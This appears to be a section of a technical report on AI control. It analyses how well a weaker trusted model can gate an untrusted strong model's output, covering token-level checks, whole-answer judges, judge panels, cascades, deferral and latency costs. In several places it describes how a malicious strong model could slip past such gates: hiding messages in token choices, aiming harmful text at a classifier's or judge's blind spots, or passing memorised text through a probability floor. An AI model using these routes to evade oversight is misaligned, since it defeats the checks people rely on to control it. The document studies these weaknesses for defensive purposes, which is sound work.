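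*ProVe* tested how well three scores identify tokens that match the large model's ordinary output, using 26,407 blocks from 300 GSM8K problems. The AUC, which is the chance that a matching token scores higher than a non-matching one, was 0.910 for the large model's own confidence, 0.960 for the 3B model's probability and 0.964 for the product of the two. *Accelerating Diffusion LLMs via Adaptive Parallel Decoding* (2025) had earlier used a similar product to check text from a diffusion model, which also predicts many tokens in parallel.

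A filter for an untrusted model couldn't rely on that model's confidence, and the small model's probability works less well alone than its AUC suggests. At thresholds that let a mismatched token into 1% of blocks, the product of the large model's confidence and the small model's probability kept 3.10 tokens per block beyond the first, compared with 2.77 for the large model's confidence alone and 2.42 for the small model's probability alone.

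### Checking for speed is different from checking for trust

In *ProVe*, a token is "wrong" if the large model would not have chosen it given all the earlier tokens. When the small model rejects a token, the large model predicts that position again with that full context. The new token becomes the first of the next block and passes automatically, so the small model can catch the large model's errors but cannot reject predictions the large model makes with full context.

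In one GSM8K example, the system kept ten tokens and stopped at the eleventh, a correct token to which the 3B model gave a probability of 12%. The first token of each block is not checked, so the next block could start with that same token. At about four tokens per block, roughly one token in four enters the text unchecked, including those at the positions where the 3B model rejected a token.

Raising the threshold θ therefore has the opposite effect from raising it in a filter for an untrusted model, which loses accuracy by rejecting good text. *ProVe* loses accuracy by accepting too much. If θ were so high that every checked token failed, each block would contribute only its first token, and the output would be exactly what the large model writes alone, with no loss of accuracy but also no speed-up and no protection.

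To control content, the gate would have to check the first token too, and it would need a rule for when it rejects the strong model's choice. With greedy decoding, trying again would produce the same token, so the system would have to use the strong model's next choice, let the weak model write the token, or abstain. Any of these could lower accuracy by far more than 0.3 points, because the rejected tokens would include facts and steps that only the strong model can supply.

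### How little a floor guarantees

Suppose the gate does check every token and rejects any with a probability below ε under the weak model. No token in the output can then be more than 1/ε times as likely as under the weak model, because its probability is at most 1 and the weak model gives it at least ε. For an answer of n tokens, multiplying these limits gives

g(y)/q(y) ≤ ε⁻ⁿ

With a floor of 1% and 100 tokens, the limit is 10²⁰⁰. Text can come very close to this limit if the strong model is nearly certain of every token and the weak model gives each one a probability just above 1%.

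In the earlier example of a memorised novel, the safe model gives each token of the passage a probability of 10%. Every token clears a floor of 5%, so the strong model could recite the passage every time. Staying within a budget of 20 bits over 100 tokens would require a floor of 87%, and the strong model could then write only tokens that the weak model was already almost certain to write.

A floor may still interrupt some copying in practice, since an invented name in a novel would probably fail at its first appearance. But a floor checks each token separately, so a long series of slightly suspicious tokens passes as easily as a single one. Anchored Decoding, by contrast, limits the total divergence.

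Other harms don't require an improbable token. A security hole that depends on one token with a 5% probability passes any floor below 5%. The strong model can also hide information in its choices between acceptable tokens. If one position in ten offers two equally acceptable choices, a 1,000-token answer can carry a 100-bit message. The strict whole-answer gate described earlier limits the message to 6.7 bits with 100 tries.

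### What carries over from speculative decoding

Most research on relaxed acceptance rules keeps the usual roles of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts and a large model checks. The acceptance formulas also apply when the weaker model is the checker, but the effect on quality reverses, because a looser rule brings the output closer to the drafting model, which in a filter is the strong one.

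#### Mixing the two distributions

One way to relax the rule is to check tokens against a weighted average of the two models instead of the checking model alone. If the checking model has weight w, the acceptance rate per token rises from 1 − TV to 1 − w × TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the models. *DIVERSED* (Wang, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) proves this and shows that a fixed average gives the best possible trade-off between rejections and distance from the checking model.

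When the weak model only checks plausibility, the output distribution is w × q + (1 − w) × p, where q is the weak model's distribution and p is the strong model's. On a question with a single-token answer, the system keeps exactly 1 − w of the accuracy gap between the two models. In the example where the strong model is right 80% of the time and the weak model 10%, a system with w = 1/2 accepts 65% of samples and answers correctly 45% of the time. But this rule puts no upper limit on the density ratio between the output and the weak model. With the same w, if the strong model is certain of a token that the weak model considers one in a million, the system outputs that token half the time.

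DIVERSED also learns to vary the weight from token to token. A small network sets the weight using both models' internal states, and training rewards it for correct answers and high acceptance. With Llama 3.1 8B checking a 1B drafter, acceptance on GSM8K rose from 45% to 73% while accuracy stayed at 67%. With Qwen3 8B and 0.6B, acceptance rose from 60% to 76%, but accuracy fell from 91% to 88%. The learned weights also transferred poorly. When the network was trained on news summaries, the Llama pair's accuracy on GSM8K was only 62%.

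To train a filter, this method would need a separate penalty for moving away from the weak model. In the usual arrangement, the reward for correct answers favours the strong model and the reward for acceptance favours the weak one, so the network has to balance the two. With the roles reversed, both rewards favour the strong model, and the network would tend to learn to accept everything.

#### A checker that makes mistakes

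SPRINTER, the method in *Speeding up Speculative Decoding via Approximate Verification* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025), uses a classifier with fewer than 1,000 parameters to predict whether the large model would assign a drafted token at least as high a probability as the small model does. The large model runs only when the classifier rejects a token. If the classifier wrongly accepts a fraction η of the tokens it should reject, the output distribution is a mixture of the two models' distributions, with weight 1 − η on the large model and η on the small model.

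The measured loss in quality was noticeable. When GPT-4 compared short continuations from SPRINTER with those from standard speculative decoding, SPRINTER's won or tied only 36% to 45% of the time. SPRINTER was 1.64 to 1.83 times as fast as standard speculative decoding.

If such a classifier predicted a weak model's decisions instead, a fraction η of the output would come from the strong model. The strong model's extra ability, and any extra harm, would get through only when the classifier made a mistake. The formula also assumes that mistakes are equally common for all tokens. A malicious strong model might find where the classifier fails most often and concentrate its harmful text there.

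#### Capping the tokens a proposer favours

*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* finds that most of the accuracy lost to mixing comes from tokens to which the drafter gives much more probability than the large model does. In a programming test with a 0.5B drafter and a 72B large model, rules that kept mixing at these tokens solved 50% to 66% of the problems. Rules that capped the probability of these tokens at a fixed multiple of the large model's probability solved 75% to 76%, about as many as exact speculative decoding.

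This cap protects quality when the drafter is small, because tokens that a small drafter strongly overrates are often mistakes. With a weak checker, the cap is the gate with slack from earlier sections, and it removes ability because the tokens that a strong model rates far above a weak one include the facts and ideas that make the strong model more capable.

Relaxed checking may also lose more accuracy on harder tasks. In the same paper, one threshold rule lost 0.38 points on GSM8K and 6.67 points on AIME, a difficult high-school maths competition. Those losses come from the small drafter's poorer writing, so the figures don't apply directly to a strong writer. But they are a reason for caution about *ProVe*, which tested no maths as hard as AIME.

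#### Longer answers

A relaxed rule can also make answers longer. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, tested five rules in 360 combinations of models and tasks. At the loosest settings, each round produced 1.34 times as many tokens on average, but answers became 1.54 times as long. Accuracy fell by at least two points in 198 of the 300 combinations with graded answers.

Under four of the five rules, the large model typically gave the extra tokens a probability of 1% to 9%. The fifth rule mostly added tokens that the large model ranked first or second. It lost only half a point of accuracy on average, and its answers did not get longer. Raising the temperature without relaxing the rule also lengthened the answers, which suggests that unlikely tokens are the cause.

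A weak model would disrupt a strong model in a similar way whenever it replaced one of the strong model's tokens with a word the strong model would rarely choose. This could matter most in long reasoning, where the large models in these experiments sometimes ran out of space before giving an answer. *ProVe* measures speed in tokens per second, so its figures would not reflect a slowdown caused by longer answers.

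#### Who decides the doubtful cases

*VIA-SD* (Xian, He and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermediate checker between the drafter and the large model. The checker handles tokens of medium confidence and passes the most doubtful ones to the large model. With Gemma 2 models of 2B and 27B parameters, the rejection rate on one set of factual questions fell from 45% to 30%. Accuracy rose from 32% to 34%, and the speed-up over ordinary decoding rose from 1.54 to 2.61 times.

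VIA-SD's intermediate checker is the large model itself with about 45% of its layers skipped, so it would share many of an untrusted model's faults. Replacing it with a separate 13B model on another set of questions reduced the speed-up from 2.32 times to 2.08 and left accuracy about the same. An independent model can therefore handle many of the routine checks. But VIA-SD sends doubtful tokens to the most capable model, which in a filter is the untrusted one. A filter would have to reject those tokens or send them to a person or a more capable trusted model.

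## What is lost when the weak model judges whole answers?

A weak model that judges whole answers can preserve all of a strong model's accuracy, and even raise it, but only if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones and the strong model can try again after a rejection. With a single try, the system loses every right answer that the judge rejects. In tests, judges missed more mistakes as the model writing the answers got stronger. Some judges also rejected every good answer to a task, so retrying could not help on that task.

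### Recognising an answer without being able to write it

In a verdict gate, the weak model accepts answer y with some probability v(y), which depends on how it judges the text and not on how likely it would be to write it. With up to R tries,

P(system returns y) = p(y) × v(y) × (1 − (1 − Z)ᴿ)/Z

where Z is again the acceptance rate for one try. The weak model's own probability for the answer, q(y), no longer appears, so the pass@R cap doesn't apply. Take the earlier example in which the strong model is right 80% of the time and the weak model 10%. A likelihood gate with unlimited retries is right 33.3% of the time. A verdict gate that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones is right 92.3% of the time.

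Recognising a good answer is sometimes far easier than producing one. Anyone with a calculator can check the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if finding them took years. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that language models can also prefer a stronger model's text to their own without being able to match it.

A model that judges answers by solving the problem itself will struggle to recognise a right answer it couldn't have produced. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. On harder problems their own solutions were more often wrong, which led them to reject right answers. In one group of hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the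 cases where it rejected a right answer.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model questions another about its answer, asking for instance how the second step follows from the first. This can expose a broken argument even if the questioning model lacks knowledge of the subject. On a set of advanced chemistry questions, every answer that the small model GPT-5.4-mini accepted from a larger model was right, but so were about 54% of the answers it did not accept.

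A verdict gate escapes the cap but loses the likelihood gate's limit, which covers every kind of bad output, including harms that nobody can recognise. It stops only what the judge detects. If the judge can't identify text from a novel, it may every time pass a page of it that the strong model has memorised, even though the judge would almost never write that page itself.

### True and false accept rates

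Two numbers describe a verdict gate. The true accept rate, τ, is the probability that it accepts a right answer, and the false accept rate, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the strong model is right with probability c, each try produces an accepted right answer with probability cτ and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − c)f. The acceptance rate Z is the sum of the two, so

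share of accepted answers that are right = cτ/(cτ + (1 − c)f)

The system returns a right answer if it accepts something within R tries and the accepted answer is right:

success after R tries = cτ/Z × (1 − (1 − Z)ᴿ)

Iyengar (2026) proves this formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* for a single task with independent tries. As R grows, the success rate approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct, and more retries cannot raise it above that share.

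| c | τ | f | Strong model alone | One try | Three tries | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 80% | 72% | 91.3% | 92.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 90% | 81% | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 6% | 14.6% | 30% |

In the second row the strong model makes half as many mistakes as in the first, but the filtered result is no better. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right, c/(1 − c), by τ/f. The better model raises the odds before filtering from 4 to 9, but its mistakes are harder to spot, so τ/f falls from 3 to about 1.3. The odds after filtering are therefore about 12 in both rows.

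In the third row, the verdicts are uninformative because the gate accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It also discards four answers in five, which cuts success in one try from 30% to 6%. Even with ten tries, success reaches only 26.8%. *Trust but Verify* reports a similar judge, Flash-Lite, which rejected right and wrong answers at roughly the same rate. Of the answers it did not accept, 90.7% were right.

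With one attempt, filtering can never increase the number of right answers, since cτ is at most c. Iyengar reports a measured example from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that AI agents try to fix. A language model judged each proposed fix, and the system kept those the judge rated at least 50% likely to be correct. With one attempt per bug, this lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, so the judge must have accepted about 77% of the correct fixes. Iyengar's planning method, which estimates a judge's error rates from a small labelled sample, selected no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

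### Filtering for correctness and filtering for safety

The gate described so far screens for wrong answers. Someone who distrusts the strong model may care more about harmful answers, such as a program with a deliberate security hole, and may tolerate ordinary mistakes.

A correctness gate can raise accuracy by removing wrong answers, but a safety gate isn't meant to remove harmless mistakes. Suppose the strong model is right 80% of the time and harmlessly wrong otherwise, and the gate accepts 90% of its answers in both cases. Success is 72% with one try and rises toward a limit of 80% with retries. The gate may also reject unusual answers more often, and these are sometimes the best ones. If it accepts 85% of right answers and 95% of harmlessly wrong ones, the limit falls to 78.2%, even with unlimited retries.

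A safety gate therefore loses every good answer that it wrongly rejects, and retrying can at best win that loss back. Retrying also changes which gate is safest. Suppose 1% of the strong model's answers are harmful, and compare two gates:

| Harmless answers accepted | Harmful answers accepted | Harm with one try | Harm with unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 0.20% | 0.22% |
| 30% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.34% |

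The second gate is stricter and halves the harm if the system stops after one rejection. If the system keeps sampling, the second gate lets through more harm than the first, because it rejects so many harmless answers that the strong model gets many more chances to produce a harmful answer that passes.

Most published false accept rates describe honest mistakes. For a malicious model that targets the judge's weak points, the rate could be much higher.

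### Why stronger models are harder to check

Zhou and colleagues tested 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o. Each model wrote 64 answers to every problem. The judges were given up to eight answers per writer and problem, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones where possible. Each judge wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict without being given the correct answer.

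Most judges accepted more than 70% of right answers. As the writers got stronger, this share rose towards 100%, but the judges also accepted far more of the wrong answers. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a newer and stronger model. If a writer is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of its right answers and 83% of its wrong ones, only 82% of the accepted answers are right.

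The researchers found a likely cause in the answers themselves. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other errors visible on the surface. Strong models make fewer of these errors. When a strong model does make a mistake, such as overlooking a case early on, the rest of its argument usually follows consistently from that mistake.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) found the same trend with a single judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, on school maths problems. The judge accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter version. The rate levelled off among the larger versions, with the results for 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters within the margin of error of one another.

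Even fixed software tests can accept a larger share of a stronger model's wrong answers. Iyengar compared 17 models on short programming problems, using a standard set of tests as the filter and a much larger set to determine which programs were correct. The standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

If the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, people can correct for some of this. Iyengar compared the scores that 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, gave to two Llama models of different sizes. With the same threshold for both Llamas, 16 of the 19 passed the larger one's wrong answers more often than the smaller one's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine did. Stronger models seem to get higher scores for all their answers, right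 or wrong, so a threshold chosen for one strong model needs rechecking when another replaces it.

#### When a weak judge matches a strong one

Overall, models that solved more problems also judged better. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with the judge's own ability. On hard maths problems, however, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected levelled off at about 65%, where 50% is chance. On hard knowledge and reasoning problems, better models were hardly better judges.

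Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a much weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B. The two were about equally useful on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and when the model writing the answers was strong, but in these cases neither judge raised accuracy by more than about ten points. The researchers measured only how often accepted answers were right, and they used the unfiltered answers when a judge rejected everything. Their figures therefore leave out most of the harm that false rejections do to a gate that abstains.

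Their results also include a real example of the case in the second row of the table above. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 27B led the 9B version by 10.3 points. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead shrank to 2.5 points. Across whole sets of problems, filtering typically removed 30% to 50% of a stronger model's lead.

A better judge can catch more mistakes, but it may also reject more right answers. Rajput and colleagues tested judges on a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to hard competition maths problems. GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while the stronger GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it accepted roughly 85% of the right ones. About 96% of the answers it accepted would then be right, compared with 61% of unfiltered answers, but a single try would produce an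 accepted right answer only about 52% of the time.

Nobody can measure these error rates from the gate's own verdicts. In another experiment, Rajput and colleagues had GPT-4o mini check a 7B model's answers and a stronger model replace the ones it rejected. Based on those verdicts, about 3% of the answers users received appeared to be wrong, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32% as the researchers retrained the 7B model. Measuring f requires a set of the strong model's own answers that have been checked for correctness without relying on the gate.

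### What wrong verdicts cost

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured how quickly a judge's value falls as its verdicts get less reliable. OLMo-2, a model with one billion parameters, wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school maths questions. A program that had the correct answers served as a perfect judge. Hou then reversed a share of its verdicts at random and used the altered verdicts to choose one of the 32 answers to each question.

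| How the system chooses | Accuracy | Share of the perfect judge's gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer at random | 0.209 | 0% |
| Perfect judge | 0.772 | 100% |
| Judge with 10% of verdicts reversed | 0.531 | 57% |
| Judge with 30% reversed | 0.287 | 14% |
| Judge with 50% reversed | 0.211 | about 0% |

Picking the most common of the 32 answers, which requires no judge, gave the right answer 45.5% of the time. This was better than using the judge with 30% of its verdicts reversed. A judge that checked only whether an answer had the required format scored 21.3%, no better than one that decided by coin flip.

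If every question were as hard as the average, the formula for accepted answers would give about 70% accuracy with 10% of verdicts reversed. The measured accuracy is only 53% because the questions vary in difficulty, which a calculation from the average ignores, as with pass@R. On a question that the model gets right 3% of the time, wrong answers are so common that only 22% of the answers the judge accepts are right. On nearly a quarter of the questions, all 32 answers were wrong, so any answer the judge accepted was wrong too.

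The same judge's errors would do much less harm with a strong writer. If the writer gets a question right 90% of the time, 98.8% of accepted answers are right when 10% of verdicts are reversed, and 95.5% are right when 30% are reversed. In this respect, the experiment exaggerates the loss from filtering a capable model. But it may also understate that loss, because Hou reversed verdicts at random, whereas real judges tend to accept the most convincing mistakes.

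### When trying again doesn't help

Two gates with the same average τ can lose very different amounts of capability. Suppose the strong model is always right and each gate accepts half of its answers. The first gate rejects answers at random, so at least one of five tries is accepted 97% of the time. The second accepts every answer on half the tasks and none on the other half, so the success rate stays at 50% however many times the strong model tries.

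The best evidence on how false rejections are distributed comes from programs used as judges. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write a checking program for each of 222 tasks, which included calling software tools, serving simulated customers and fixing code. They then ran the programs on 4,993 solutions that the models had not seen. The solutions for each task included several valid ones, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to trick the checker.

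The models' programs rejected 79% to 96% of bad solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of good ones. For the nine models with detailed records, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task, so no number of retries would have got a good solution through on those tasks. About a third of GPT-6 Astra's programs rejected every solution.

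In one case, a customer wanted to apply for a new credit card and close an old one. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted actions, but left out a harmless request to look up the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions included that request, so the checker rejected them all. GPT-6 Astra had never confirmed that the checker accepted a complete valid solution while writing it.

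*VerifierBench* did not test small language models that read answers, and they may fail less uniformly than a program with a faulty rule. But a judge that solves a problem incorrectly and compares answers with its own will reject most right answers to that problem, so some clustering of wrong rejections by problem seems likely. Zhou and colleagues found that true accept rates were lower on hard problems and varied more among them.

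When the gate rejects every right answer to a task, retrying only raises the chance of returning a wrong one. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time, and the gate accepts no right answers and 10% of wrong ones. One try returns a wrong answer 1% of the time, and up to ten tries do so 9.6% of the time. A retry limit is useful because a long run of rejected answers from a capable model suggests that the gate may be wrong.

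Yin and colleagues suggest testing a checker on a solution known to be correct and on other solutions that the task permits, though they did not measure how much this would help. Such tests matter particularly for safety because a gate can look safe by rejecting nearly everything. On tasks that involved changing data in a simulated environment, the programs GPT-5.6 Sol wrote rejected every deliberate trick but accepted only 23% of valid solutions.

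### Adding more judges

If one weak judge makes too many mistakes, combining several might help. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for this idea. Its system, Weaver, combines 33 reward models and judges with up to 72 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B generated 100 answers to each question in four sets of maths, science and general knowledge questions, and Weaver selected the answer it scored as most likely to be right.

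| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Ten top-ranked reward models, scores averaged | 69.1% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect judge | 91.9% |

Weaver gained far more than simple averaging because it gives the more accurate judges more weight. It needs few labelled answers to estimate their accuracy. If two judges make independent mistakes, how often they agree depends only on how often each accepts right answers and wrong ones, and on the share of answers that are right. Weaver gets a rough estimate of that share by labelling 1% of the questions. It then finds the accept rates that best fit the agreement between all pairs of judges, and uses them to calculate the probability that each answer is right.

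This is only indirect evidence about a weak filter. Some of the judges were as large as the writer, and in the test that limited judges to 8 billion parameters, the writer was also an 8B model. Weaver also picks the best of 100 answers and never abstains, so its accuracy doesn't show how many good answers a gate would reject. The result may not carry over to other questions. Weaver raised accuracy from 42.9% to 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. But when Iyengar used Weaver's scores to choose among answers from an older Llama 70B model on 646 GPQA questions, accuracy was only about 43%, lower than with a single verdict from a randomly chosen judge.

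#### Judges that make the same mistakes

Weaver's calculation assumes that judges make independent mistakes, but judges often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine large models from seven companies to decide how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The majority opinion of 100 people counted as the correct answer. On 1,000 pairs, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes would have been right about 94% of the time.

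Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding further judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. (Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so agreement may mean more on clearer questions.)

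Iyengar found similar blind spots in maths. Eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to competition problems, and a third of those answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine verdicts raised the true accept rate from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the false accept rate from 50.7% to 53.4%, and final accuracy barely changed. The extra verdicts helped more on GPQA, where they lowered the false accept rate by a quarter and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

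#### Gates in a row

A filter could instead require an answer to pass several gates in a row. If each gate independently accepts 30% of wrong answers, only 0.24% pass all five gates in a row of five. But each gate would also accept 30% if the same three wrong answers in ten passed every gate, and then five gates would let through as many wrong answers as one.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes the cases between these extremes. Let a be the probability that a gate accepts a given wrong answer, which varies by answer. The share of wrong answers that pass k gates is the average of aᵏ. The first gate removes the obvious mistakes, so those that remain are more likely to be accepted, and each gate removes a smaller share of the wrong answers it receives than the one before.

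In Han's main example, half of the answers are right, the gates accept every right answer, and the average false accept rate is 30%. If two gates' verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, 95.3% of accepted answers are right after five gates. Assuming independence would give 99.8%, which underestimates the error rate by a factor of 20. If 5% of wrong answers always pass every gate, accuracy in this example can't exceed 95.2%, however many gates the system uses.

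Extra gates also reject right answers. Five independent gates that each accept 90% of right answers together accept only 59% of them. Han shows that extra gates can also make accepted answers less accurate. In one example, the gates accept 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, but more wrong answers than right ones pass almost every time. Accuracy among accepted answers rises from 69% after one gate to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. Han checked the theory only on simulated data.

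Han advises using gates that fail in different ways, by varying the model family or the evidence each gate relies on. Kohli's panel suggests that varying the family is not enough, since its nine judges came from seven families. Running tests on the code or searching for a claim's source is more likely to catch a mistake that looks convincing.

### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger check

The most promising way to recover lost answers is to send the weak judge's uncertain cases to a better judge. In a filter for an untrusted model, the better judge could be a person or a more capable trusted model.

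In the first row of the earlier table, where c is 0.8, τ is 0.9 and f is 0.3, the gate rejects 22% of answers. A perfect second check of those answers would recover all the right ones, raising success in one try from 72% to 80%. But it would not review the 6% of answers that are wrong and accepted. To catch some of these, the system must also send the second check answers that the weak judge would have accepted with little confidence.

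Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) show in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that if the weak judge's scores are calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 0.7 are right 70% of the time, the best rule is to accept answers above one threshold, reject those below a lower one, and send the rest to a strong check. Accepting an answer without further checks gets riskier as its score falls, and rejecting it gets riskier as its score rises, while the strong check takes the same resources at any score, so it is worth using only in the middle. A more decisive weak judge, whose scores are closer to 0 or 1, needs the strong check less often. Calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful, because a judge that gives every answer the same score can be perfectly calibrated.

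Nobody knows the right thresholds in advance, so the method adjusts them as it goes. It also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong check, because otherwise bad answers it had accepted would go undetected. The researchers prove that both error rates stay close to chosen limits over time, whatever questions arrive and however poor the weak judge is. With a poor judge, the method uses the strong check more often.

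In tests on small Sudoku puzzles, the judge checked each digit as the model proposed it, and in tests on competition maths, it checked whole solutions.

| Task | Method | Accuracy | Strong checks per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Weak judge only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Sudoku | Both, strict error limits | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Sudoku | Both, looser error limits | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Sudoku | Strong check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |
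| Hardest maths | Both | 60% | 2 |
| Hardest maths | Strong check every time | 63.5% | 2.8 |

On Sudoku, the method kept 90% of the strong check's advantage with 46% fewer strong checks. On the hardest maths problems, the weak scores were less decisive, so using 29% fewer strong checks lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

The saving can disappear when the weak judge sends many answers on for further checking. GPT-4.1, the strict judge in the tests by Rajput and colleagues, would have sent on 46% of hard maths answers. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) used a cheap model called Jev to check whether documents supported a claim, and sent 29.9% of claims on to a leading language model. This cost roughly 70% less than sending them all, but 61 times as much as using Jev alone. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The share of unsupported claims that the system accepted fell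 from 23.2% to 19.2%, a difference of borderline significance.

Deferring more cases to a stronger checker doesn't always improve accuracy, even with unlimited compute, because the stronger checker makes mistakes too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) combined a classifier that needs little compute with a language model that took over when the classifier was unsure. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to the language model raised the error rate, although these measurements were very uncertain.

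Deferral works best against honest mistakes that the weak judge is unsure about. A malicious model that had learned which harmful answers the judge confidently accepts would rarely trigger deferral, so only the random checks could catch those answers. If the system rechecks 5% of confident cases, there is a 36% chance that it rechecks none of 20 such answers.

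## How much time and computing does the gate add?

The check itself usually adds little time or computing, because a small model can read an answer much faster than a large model can write one. Most of the increase comes from rejections. A gate that accepts 30% of whole answers makes the average wait more than three times as long. Checking shorter pieces reduces the time and computing spent on rejected text and lets text reach the user sooner, but it requires more checks and gives a weaker guarantee.

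### Why rejections dominate

Suppose the strong model takes G seconds to write an answer, the weak model takes C seconds to check it, and each answer passes with probability Z. The system needs 1/Z tries on average, so

expected wait = (G + C)/Z

If writing a sample takes 20 seconds, checking it takes 0.5 seconds and Z is 0.3, the system needs 3.3 tries on average and the expected wait is 68 seconds. An instant check would shorten the wait by less than 2 seconds, while raising Z to 0.4 would shorten it by 17.

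The wait also varies widely. In this example, 30% of users get an answer after 20.5 seconds, but 6% are still waiting after 164 seconds because their first eight tries all failed. The average wait is longer if some prompts are harder to get past the gate than others. If Z is 0.5 for half of the prompts and 0.1 for the rest, Z still averages 0.3, but the average wait rises to 123 seconds.

A strict likelihood gate makes the wait for long answers impractically long. In the earlier two-token language, the overlap for 1,000 tokens was at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹. At 20.5 seconds per try, the expected wait would be more than 30,000 years.

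#### Drawing several answers at once

The strong model can shorten the wait by writing several answers in parallel. In the same example, with no retry limit:

| Answers drawn at once | Chance that the first round succeeds | Average wait | Answers written on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 68 s | 3.3 |
| 3 | 66% | 31 s | 4.6 |
| 8 | 94% | 22 s | 8.5 |

Generating eight answers in parallel gives a 94% chance of success in about 20 seconds, but takes eight times as much computing as generating one. The eight answers count as R = 8 in the guarantee, even though the user waits for only one round. A second round of eight would make R = 16.

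The burden of generating extra answers depends on how busy the hardware is. A chip generating a single answer spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. It can apply the same weights to eight answers at once in little more time. On a busy server, the extra answers take capacity away from other users.

### Reading is cheap, but written reasoning is not

A likelihood gate needs one pass of the weak model, which processes all the tokens in parallel. The strong model's probabilities require no extra computation because it already calculated them while writing. A verdict gate can be just as fast if the weak model outputs a score immediately, but any reasoning it writes first has to be generated one token at a time.

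In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built filters for Anthropic that screen prompts and answers for information about weapons. In their sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, the average prompt, including the earlier conversation, had 19,323 tokens and the average answer had 607. The trained filters wrote at most one token per check. A version that reasoned before judging an answer wrote about 250 tokens, or 41% of the average answer's length.

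If the weak model writes 100 tokens per second, 250 tokens of reasoning would raise the expected wait in the example from 68 to 77 seconds, and 2,000 tokens would raise it to 135 seconds.

### Checking tokens, blocks or whole answers

Suppose the 20-second answer consists of ten blocks, each with an independent 89% chance of passing. All ten then pass about 30% of the time, as in the example. If the strong model rewrites only the blocks that fail, it writes for 22.6 seconds on average, and the expected wait is about 23 seconds instead of 68. However, the allowed increase in risk then multiplies across blocks, as in the earlier ten-step task.

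Kang, Chen and Li measured a saving of this kind in *C-SafeGen* (2026). Their system checks the text after each claim (roughly a sentence) and rewrites the claim if a guard model flags it as unsafe. This took about 7 seconds per prompt, while writing ten whole answers and choosing the safest took more than 40. The test prompts were attacks designed to produce harmful text, so rejections were probably much more common than in ordinary use.

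Both models use a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text they have already processed. After a rejection, the system has to discard only the results for the rejected part. When Kang and colleagues kept the guard's cached results for approved claims, the time fell below 5 seconds.

They also state that rewriting claims gives the same output distribution as rejecting whole answers, provided that one unsafe claim makes the whole answer unsafe. This isn't true in general, because the system never revises an approved claim. Suppose two openings are equally likely and both pass, but 90% of continuations fail after the first and none fail after the second. Rejecting whole answers leaves the first opening in about 9% of outputs, while rewriting only the continuation leaves it in 50%.

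#### Communication between the models

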